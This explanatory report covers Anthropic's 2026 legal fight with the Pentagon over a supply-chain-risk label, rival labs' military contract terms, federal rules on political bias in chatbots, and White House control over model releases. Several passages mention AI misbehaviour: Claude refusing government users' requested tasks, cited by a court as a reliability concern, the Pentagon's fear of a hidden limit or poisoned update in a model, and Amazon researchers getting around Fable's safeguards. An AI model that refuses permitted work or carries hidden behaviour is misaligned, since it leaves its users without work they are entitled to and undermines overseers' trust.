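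This distrust is harder to resolve with AI models than with ordinary software, which engineers can inspect line by line. Nobody can read a model's weights and be sure what it will do in every situation. The Pentagon argued that a new version of Claude could therefore contain a hidden limit reflecting Anthropic's moral views, and that testers might miss it. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that the military needs "full access" to any Anthropic model built into its sensitive systems.

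Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military relies on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, and filed a brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

Finally, the government said judges are badly placed to second-guess any of this. It argued in its brief that courts should defer to the secretary most on predictions about national security, according to Law & Crime, a legal news site.

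### Anthropic's case

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the company "has never challenged that fundamental prerogative". Anthropic complained that Hegseth had bypassed the ordinary ways of dropping a supplier and used a law against sabotage to punish the company for its public statements and its position in the talks.

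Anthropic also disputed the technical basis for the designation. Michael's memo warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon has to accept any new version, which its own testers and outside cloud companies examine first. The government produced no evidence to the contrary. By the summer, its lawyers were telling the district court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and relying instead on the risk of a poisoned update.

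The principle that suppliers should not set military policy is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk. One practical argument for the designation is that the Pentagon also received Claude through other contractors' products, so cancelling its own agreement would not have removed the model. But Michael's memo did not give this reason, and ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of suspended or barred subcontractors.

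### Two laws and four rulings

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. One went to Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee in San Francisco. She reviewed the designation under section 3252, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The other went to the D.C. Circuit and concerned the designation under section 4713.

The definition in section 3252 concerns an "adversary", while the one in section 4713 refers to "any person" and also covers someone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Section 4713 probably gives the government more latitude, because the government does not have to describe an American company as an adversary to use it.

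| Date in 2026 | Court | What it reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California (Lin) | Section 3252 designation, Trump's order, Hegseth's commercial ban | Blocked for the duration of the case |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 designation | Left in force for the duration of the case |
| August 27 | Northern District of California (Lin) | As in March | Ruled unlawful |
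| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 designation | Upheld, 2–1 |

On **March 26**, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can give when a party is likely to win its case and would be harmed in the meantime. *Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Jones Walker, reports that she called the government's theory "Orwellian". The injunction restored the situation that existed before February 27, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the Pentagon from lawfully changing supplier. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency pause, so the injunction stayed in force.

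On April 8, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they set an early hearing. The judges decided who should bear the risk of waiting and did not settle whether the designation was lawful.

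Through the summer, the two orders allowed civilian agencies to go back to Claude, but a designation against Anthropic remained in force for the Pentagon and its contractors.

Lin issued a 59-page final decision on August 27. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

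Lin's order relied heavily on the government's own words as evidence of motive. Michael's memo said the risk had grown from a manageable business negotiation into an "unacceptable" threat, partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the two exclusions for about two years without recording a supply-chain concern. Lin also read a government filing as conceding that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed on February 27, because the Pentagon would still have feared a tampered model.

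She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because the company had no chance to answer the accusations before it lost its right to compete for federal work. If the Pentagon had asked, Anthropic could have explained that it had no remote control over Claude.

Lin then found several breaches of section 3252. She read the statute as covering covert acts and hacks, not a company's open insistence on a contract term. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was also the negotiator, instead of the under secretary for intelligence, as required. Michael dated it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Nothing in the file described what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

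Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and, on some claims, ruled for agencies that had taken either no relevant action or only interim steps.

On September 3, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The post was accurate if he meant the section 4713 designation, which was not before Lin and which the D.C. Circuit had left in force, although it sounds like defiance of her.

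On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk in Claude's continued use. Stanciuc reported that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation overseas. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion, and it left the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

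Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a contractor that openly enforces its own limits is not a supply-chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her argument is close to Lin's, although she was interpreting the other statute.

### Why the courts disagreed

The difference between the statutes explains only part of the split, because the courts also drew different conclusions from similar facts. The majority counted Claude's refusals as evidence that it might be unreliable in military operations. Lin discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice. Both courts could be right, since an innocent refusal can still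 be a problem for a user who needs an answer.

The majority and Lin disagreed about motive, with the majority pointing to the rejected contract term and Lin to the public criticism. This disagreement matters more for understanding how Washington presses companies. Timing cannot settle it, because Amodei refused the term and made the criticism in the same statement, on February 26.

Some of the evidence supports the majority's view that the contract dispute, rather than Anthropic's public statements, led to the designation. Amodei had published a long essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and discussed the subject in a newspaper interview on February 12, and neither led to a designation. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term. But the memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among its reasons, and the ban on unrelated commercial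 business went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to replace a supplier. Most likely, the refusal started the conflict and the publicity made the punishment harsher.

If the government acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, another supplier can avoid the same treatment by signing, or perhaps by never bidding. If it acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, a supplier might refuse quietly and lose only the contract.

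### Where the case stands in December 2026

After the D.C. Circuit panel ruled on the merits, Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but two of the three judges on Anthropic's panel were Trump appointees, and the full court also includes judges who were not on that panel.

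The Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude therefore stands for now and covers contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling against the government-wide ban and the section 3252 designation remained in effect after the D.C. Circuit's decision, according to ABC News. The government's appeal of her March injunction had been on hold at the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, until the D.C. Circuit decided.

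### What the dispute cost

The contract itself was Anthropic's smallest loss. It was worth at most $200 million, about 0.15 percent of the $131 billion that the company later reported having on hand. It is unclear how much of the contract Anthropic lost, or when. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation. But the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, which she attributed to her injunction.

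The larger danger was that other companies would drop Claude to protect their own government business. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and billions of dollars of its total 2026 revenue. It made these forecasts while seeking an injunction, which stopped many of the measures within a month. The losses on record are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

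Anthropic's overall business kept growing. The government cited news reports from April and June of rising revenue, and the company's higher valuation, as evidence that it had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force by then. The growth is also weak evidence of how much the dispute hurt the company, which might have grown faster without it. Nor does it show that customers came to Anthropic because it had stood up to the Pentagon.

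The D.C. Circuit's ruling may lead more contractors to drop Anthropic. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation does not require that, but a company that does both military and civilian work may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no Claude-written code has reached a Pentagon system.

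In April, a contracting industry source said other companies feared being disqualified for past decisions or public positions rather than poor work, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, called the September ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). This fear may help the Pentagon get the next supplier to accept its terms, but it could also discourage good suppliers from bidding.

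The dispute also hurt the Pentagon. Michael said in May that it had depended on a single AI vendor, and that integrating a model into classified systems takes much more work than installing it on a public cloud. He said the Pentagon would "never again" rely on one model. The dispute gave it a reason to find more suppliers, which also weakens each supplier's bargaining position.

Officials continued to want Anthropic's technology. The company briefed several agencies on Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities, before releasing it outside the company in April. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Around the same time, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos. The agency is part of the Pentagon, so the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while removing the company's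 products from its systems. The government gave Lin no explanation for this. The simplest explanation is that Mythos was too useful to give up, which also suggests that officials did not regard Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

### What Congress did

Congress's formal role in the designation was to receive the secretary's notice under section 3252. The notice must discuss the less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that contained no such discussion. According to Lin's order, Congress did not request further information.

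The government argued that the flaws in its procedure were harmless. Lin disagreed and refused to treat Congress's silence as approval, because nobody could know what the committees would have done with a proper explanation. The notice requirement, which Congress wrote in 2010, therefore helped Anthropic in court, although the committees had not used it to challenge Hegseth.

Sitting members of Congress also stayed out of the D.C. Circuit case, though members often file supporting briefs when they think the executive has misused a statute. The Clearinghouse docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former military service secretaries, former defence secretary Leon Panetta, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, but none from a current senator or representative.

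Members of Congress can also apply pressure through private calls and public criticism, which court dockets don't record. If they did so here, it did not end the dispute. The Pentagon was still defending the designation in September, and Anthropic was still fighting it in October. The changes in either side's position came from court orders or executive actions.

The Pentagon argues that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the military does with AI. Congress could still settle the question by passing such limits. If it banned using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or required a human decision before a weapon kills, a contract for "all lawful uses" would automatically exclude those uses. Anthropic would get much of the protection it asked for, and the Pentagon would not have to accept a supplier's veto.

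## What did the companies that kept their government contracts agree to?

xAI, OpenAI and Google all accepted the term that Anthropic refused, and let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. They differ in how much control they kept over the models afterwards. Civilian agencies buy under separate rules, and since July 2025 the White House has told them to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral.

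### OpenAI's agreement

Claude was the only model on the military's most sensitive systems until xAI signed a deal for Grok. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the deal on February 23, the day before Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The Pentagon might soon need a replacement for Claude, so it sped up its talks with Google and OpenAI. Officials insisted that both companies would have to accept use for "all lawful purposes". One source said OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal".

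OpenAI reached an agreement four days later, within hours of Trump's order to stop using Claude. The clash with Anthropic evidently hurried the Pentagon, which had restarted talks with OpenAI. Its effect on OpenAI is less clear. Seeing a rival lose its government business gave OpenAI a reason to sign quickly, but the Pentagon was in a weak position to bargain because it had just dropped its main supplier. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI explained that it wanted the military to have strong models and hoped to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the AI labs. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and opposed Anthropic's designation.

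OpenAI listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two resemble Anthropic's exclusions, which applied even to uses the law allowed. But the contract excerpts OpenAI published permit "all lawful purposes" and limit them mostly by pointing to existing law. For example, one clause bars the military from letting the model direct an autonomous weapon on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

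OpenAI says later changes in the law would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. This could matter because, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle which version applies.

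On March 2, three days after the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened its language on surveillance. The new text bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate tracking" with personal data bought from commercial sources. Agencies can often buy such data without a warrant, so the ban goes further than a promise to obey the law. It also partly addresses Anthropic's worry that existing law was not written for AI. Because the ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, it could still allow surveillance that the Pentagon calls incidental. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the models.

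OpenAI relies on technical controls as well. It runs the models in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's users. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so OpenAI has some basis for claiming that its red lines are easier to enforce. The cloud restriction offers limited protection, though, because a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a weapon with a working data link.

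Officials and outside observers disagreed with OpenAI about how its terms compared with Anthropic's. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, described them as the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* noted that chief executive Sam Altman's first statement did not include a ban on fully autonomous weapons and stayed close to existing Pentagon policy. OpenAI compared its deal with Anthropic's original contract, which had no similar technical controls. Both comparisons can be right, because OpenAI got better means of enforcement and Anthropic had wanted broader prohibitions.

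*At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many users dropped ChatGPT and downloaded Claude, but gives no figures. AI researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among those who praised Anthropic's refusal. The March 2 amendment came during this backlash and covered one of critics' main concerns. OpenAI presented it as a clarification of what both sides already intended.

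### What xAI and Google accepted

| | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal for classified work | By February 23, 2026 | February 27, 2026; amended March 2 | April 27, 2026 |
| Permitted use | "All lawful use" | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No limit disclosed | Explicit ban on intentional surveillance | Stated opposition to mass surveillance; reportedly not binding |
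| Autonomous weapons | No limit disclosed | Human control where law or policy requires it | Stated opposition without "appropriate human oversight"; reportedly not binding |
| Control of safety settings | Not disclosed | OpenAI | Google, but it adjusts them at the government's request |
| Source of the terms | A defence official | Excerpts published by OpenAI | Press reports, mostly from unnamed sources |

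Google's terms look looser than OpenAI's. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. The contract gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

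Google has not confirmed the specific terms of its Pentagon deal, and the phrase "any lawful government purpose" came from a single anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. However, a source confirmed to Axios that the agreement covers "all lawful use". Google says it gives the military access to its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms. If so, the Pentagon gets the same models as other customers, but it can ask for different safety settings.

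Google's management also gave less weight to employees' objections than it once had. In 2018 a staff revolt made Google give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 deal, but management went ahead anyway (Fortune, 2026). Google did leave a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The company seems to have been willing to sell a general-purpose model that might end up in a weapon system, but not to build the system itself.

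By May the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (by then xAI's owner), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and gives the purpose of all eight agreements as "lawful operational use". Neither Anthropic nor Meta was on the list.

Companies remain under pressure after they sign. The June 2026 memorandum also allows the government to terminate contracts with suppliers that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" of US citizens with advanced AI, but this ban, like most of the limits in OpenAI's contract, only restates existing law.

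### The order against "woke AI"

The main rule on the politics of government chatbots is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It lets agencies buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

- *Truth-seeking.* A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
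- *Ideological neutrality.* A model must not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The order's examples of bias include a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in its images. Google had paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 because of this kind of error.

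The order covers only what the government buys, and it advises officials to be "hesitant" about regulating models in the private market. Developers can satisfy much of the neutrality principle by disclosing their instructions to the model, so a company that openly tells its model to favour one view may be in a better legal position than one that does so secretly. The principle is still hard to apply, because the order treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as ideological concepts, while many social scientists study them as empirical questions. Officials could disagree about whether an honest answer about the evidence on hiring discrimination is truthful or ideological.

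The White House budget office turned the principles into guidance three weeks after its 120-day deadline. Its director's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to put compliance terms into all new contracts for language models and to update their buying procedures by March 11, 2026. Agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Models for national security systems are exempt, though the guidance encourages agencies to follow it for those models where they can. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

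Sellers mostly have to supply paperwork. Each must provide its acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way for officials to report biased answers. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency can also ask for the hidden instructions that steer the model's answers, the results of the company's own bias tests, or a list of changes made to satisfy foreign governments, but it should avoid demanding model weights. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and, under the order, may have to pay to remove its product. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

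In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to develop benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying AI, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. He also called for models without usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications", so the memo combined the dispute over political bias with the one over military use.

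### How the contract clause got weaker

The General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft of a standard contract clause for civilian agencies that included both demands on March 6, 2026, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies a licence to use a model for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the model from refusing a request because of its maker's policies. It did not require companies to retrain a model, so they would probably have complied by changing the model's instructions or filters. The draft also repeated the two principles from the "woke AI" order almost word for word.

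GSA's second draft, in June, dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected, and their complaints included the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

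The final clause, which took effect on October 19, gave them more of what they wanted. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. A seller must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model accurate and objective on factual questions. If an agency ends an order because the seller broke the terms, the clause caps the seller's liability for removing the product at 25 percent of the order's value.

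GSA kept the right to run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time. The clause overrides a company's own terms of service where the two conflict, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Trump's order and the budget office's guidance remain in force, so an individual agency could still ask for more.

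In this case, the companies won more changes to the government's terms than they made to their own. GSA publicly asked for comments, and many suppliers wanted the same edits, so none of them had to refuse alone. Anthropic had to negotiate by itself under a three-day deadline.

### Did the buying rules change the models?

Much of the companies' 2025 work on political bias began before the order. In February OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to stress that they should not push an agenda. In April Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left, and that its new Llama 4 refused fewer questions on contested political topics. In early July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported, and withdrew the instruction within days, after Grok praised Hitler. These companies may have anticipated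 what the new administration would want. They also had commercial reasons, since about half of American voters had just chosen Trump and many of them distrusted chatbots.

OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025, with about 500 prompts, some neutral and some politically loaded, on 100 topics. An AI grader checked the answers for signs of bias, such as presenting an opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than earlier models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 15 days after the order, so it must have done most of the training before the order.

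In November Anthropic compared six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair asked for the same kind of help, but from opposing political perspectives. Claude graded whether the two answers were equally good.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Before the order | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Before the order | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | After the order | 95% |
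| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | After the order | 94% |
| GPT-5 | After the order | 89% |
| Llama 4 | Before the order | 66% |

The two best scores went to models that came out before July 23. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model to grade the answers, so small differences between companies mean little. Still, there is no evidence in these scores that models became more even-handed after the order.

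In a study published in May 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought that most models leaned left, and simply telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study was finished before the order, so it provides an independent baseline but can't show what happened afterwards. Someone could repeat it with newer models, including some that their makers don't sell to the US government. If the perceived slant had changed only in the models on sale to agencies, the order would be a likely cause.

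None of these measurements isolates the order's effect. OpenAI and Anthropic also published their tests before the budget office issued its guidance in December 2025, so the tests cannot show whether the contract terms that followed changed anything. The companies may even have influenced the guidance. It suggests testing "prompt pairs" on political topics, a method Anthropic had published four weeks earlier, although researchers had used similar tests for years.

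The public may also be unable to see the effects of the buying rules. A company can give agencies different instructions or filters without changing the model that everyone else uses. Google's agreement to adjust its safety settings for the Pentagon allows this, and outsiders cannot test a model on a classified network.

### How much money was at stake

Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for these models at first. In August 2025, two weeks after the "woke AI" order, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic matched the price and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. The penalty in GSA's final clause, 25 percent of the order, would be 25 cents on a $1 order.

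The companies probably hoped that officials would get used to their products and pay full price later, since they were plainly not after immediate revenue. A cheap offer was also an easy way to win goodwill from a new administration.

The Pentagon offered more money, giving OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic agreements in 2025 worth up to $200 million each, and Google's classified deal amended a contract of about that size, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). The full amount isn't guaranteed. If the Pentagon spent all $200 million in one year, it would equal less than 0.1 percent of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company ($350 billion) and about 1.5 percent of OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue ($13 billion). xAI's reported revenue was $107 million in the third quarter of 2025, so the same sum would be nearly half of its annual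 revenue at that rate.

The AI contracts alone could therefore explain why xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, but they hardly explain why Google or OpenAI did. Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had other government business to protect. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share up to $9 billion of cloud computing work. In April 2025 SpaceX won about $5.9 billion in military rocket launches, almost 30 times the most that xAI's contract could pay.

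A supplier that refused also risked losing customers outside the government. OpenAI signed hours after Hegseth announced his ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, and before Anthropic gave a court its forecasts of lost revenue. Google signed after Anthropic had submitted those forecasts.

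## How did the White House gain a say over when new models are released?

A developer that dislikes the Pentagon's contract terms can decline to sell to it. In the summer of 2026 the executive branch also began to influence when developers released models to everyone else, and who could use them first. Officials used a voluntary scheme, one export directive and a series of requests, without any new law from Congress. The companies did most of what officials asked.

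### Who could use Mythos

Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed officials in spring 2026, can link previously unknown software flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release. In April 2026, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could repair their own software first. The programme, called Project Glasswing, then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

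Foreign governments and businesses wanted access too. Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that officials had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that it quickly did. SK Telecom, which some reports named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

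Officials were therefore approving Mythos users before any formal approval process existed. Anthropic agreed to at least some of the administration's requests, but it lost some trust over the longer list. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released its next model.

The Commerce Department signed its new testing agreements in May and had also renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House was considering going further and requiring a government review of new models before release. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* attributes the change to Mythos, growing public concern in both parties and the departure of David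 Sacks as Trump's AI adviser. Some officials compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

### What the June 2 order asked for

The order that Trump signed on June 2 was milder. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer could do three things:

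- ask the government whether a model under development was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. For example, the government could receive a model on June 1 and the partners on July 1. The public would then wait until the partner stage ended, and the order set no limit on how long that stage could last.

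The industry had already won a shorter wait before new models are released. The draft order that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. White House officials later cited this as a ban on licensing, but it means only that the section creates no licensing power. Another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, including the export law behind Commerce's private letters.

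*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the order as "voluntary in form" but noted that it created a substantial system for reviewing models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers on Anthropic.

### Two accounts of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards in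 the weeks before the release.

On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. It is unclear whether Jassy volunteered the information. Herrera and Nolan report that he raised it on a call about something else, and that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, cite a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials.

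Administration officials say they spent the next day trying to avoid an order. Bessent met with national cyber director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles on Friday morning, June 12. Amodei then had three calls with groups of officials, who urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and fix the problem with the government's help. The officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a fuller copy of Cai and Haslett's report.

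Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, said more bluntly that officials had asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had reluctantly imposed the controls (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model.

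An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without explaining further. Amodei argued that the weakness was narrow, that other models could produce the same results, and that it did not show a flaw in Fable's safety systems. The two sides also disagree about how hard he was to reach. Officials said they had heard he was at a wellness retreat, which a spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request.

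The accounts agree that officials asked for a withdrawal before ordering anything, and that Anthropic left the models online. They disagree about whether Anthropic had enough information to decide, and whether asking for more time was a refusal. In practice it was, because Fable was still available when the 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 p.m. But refusing a request is easier to defend when officials will not explain the threat.

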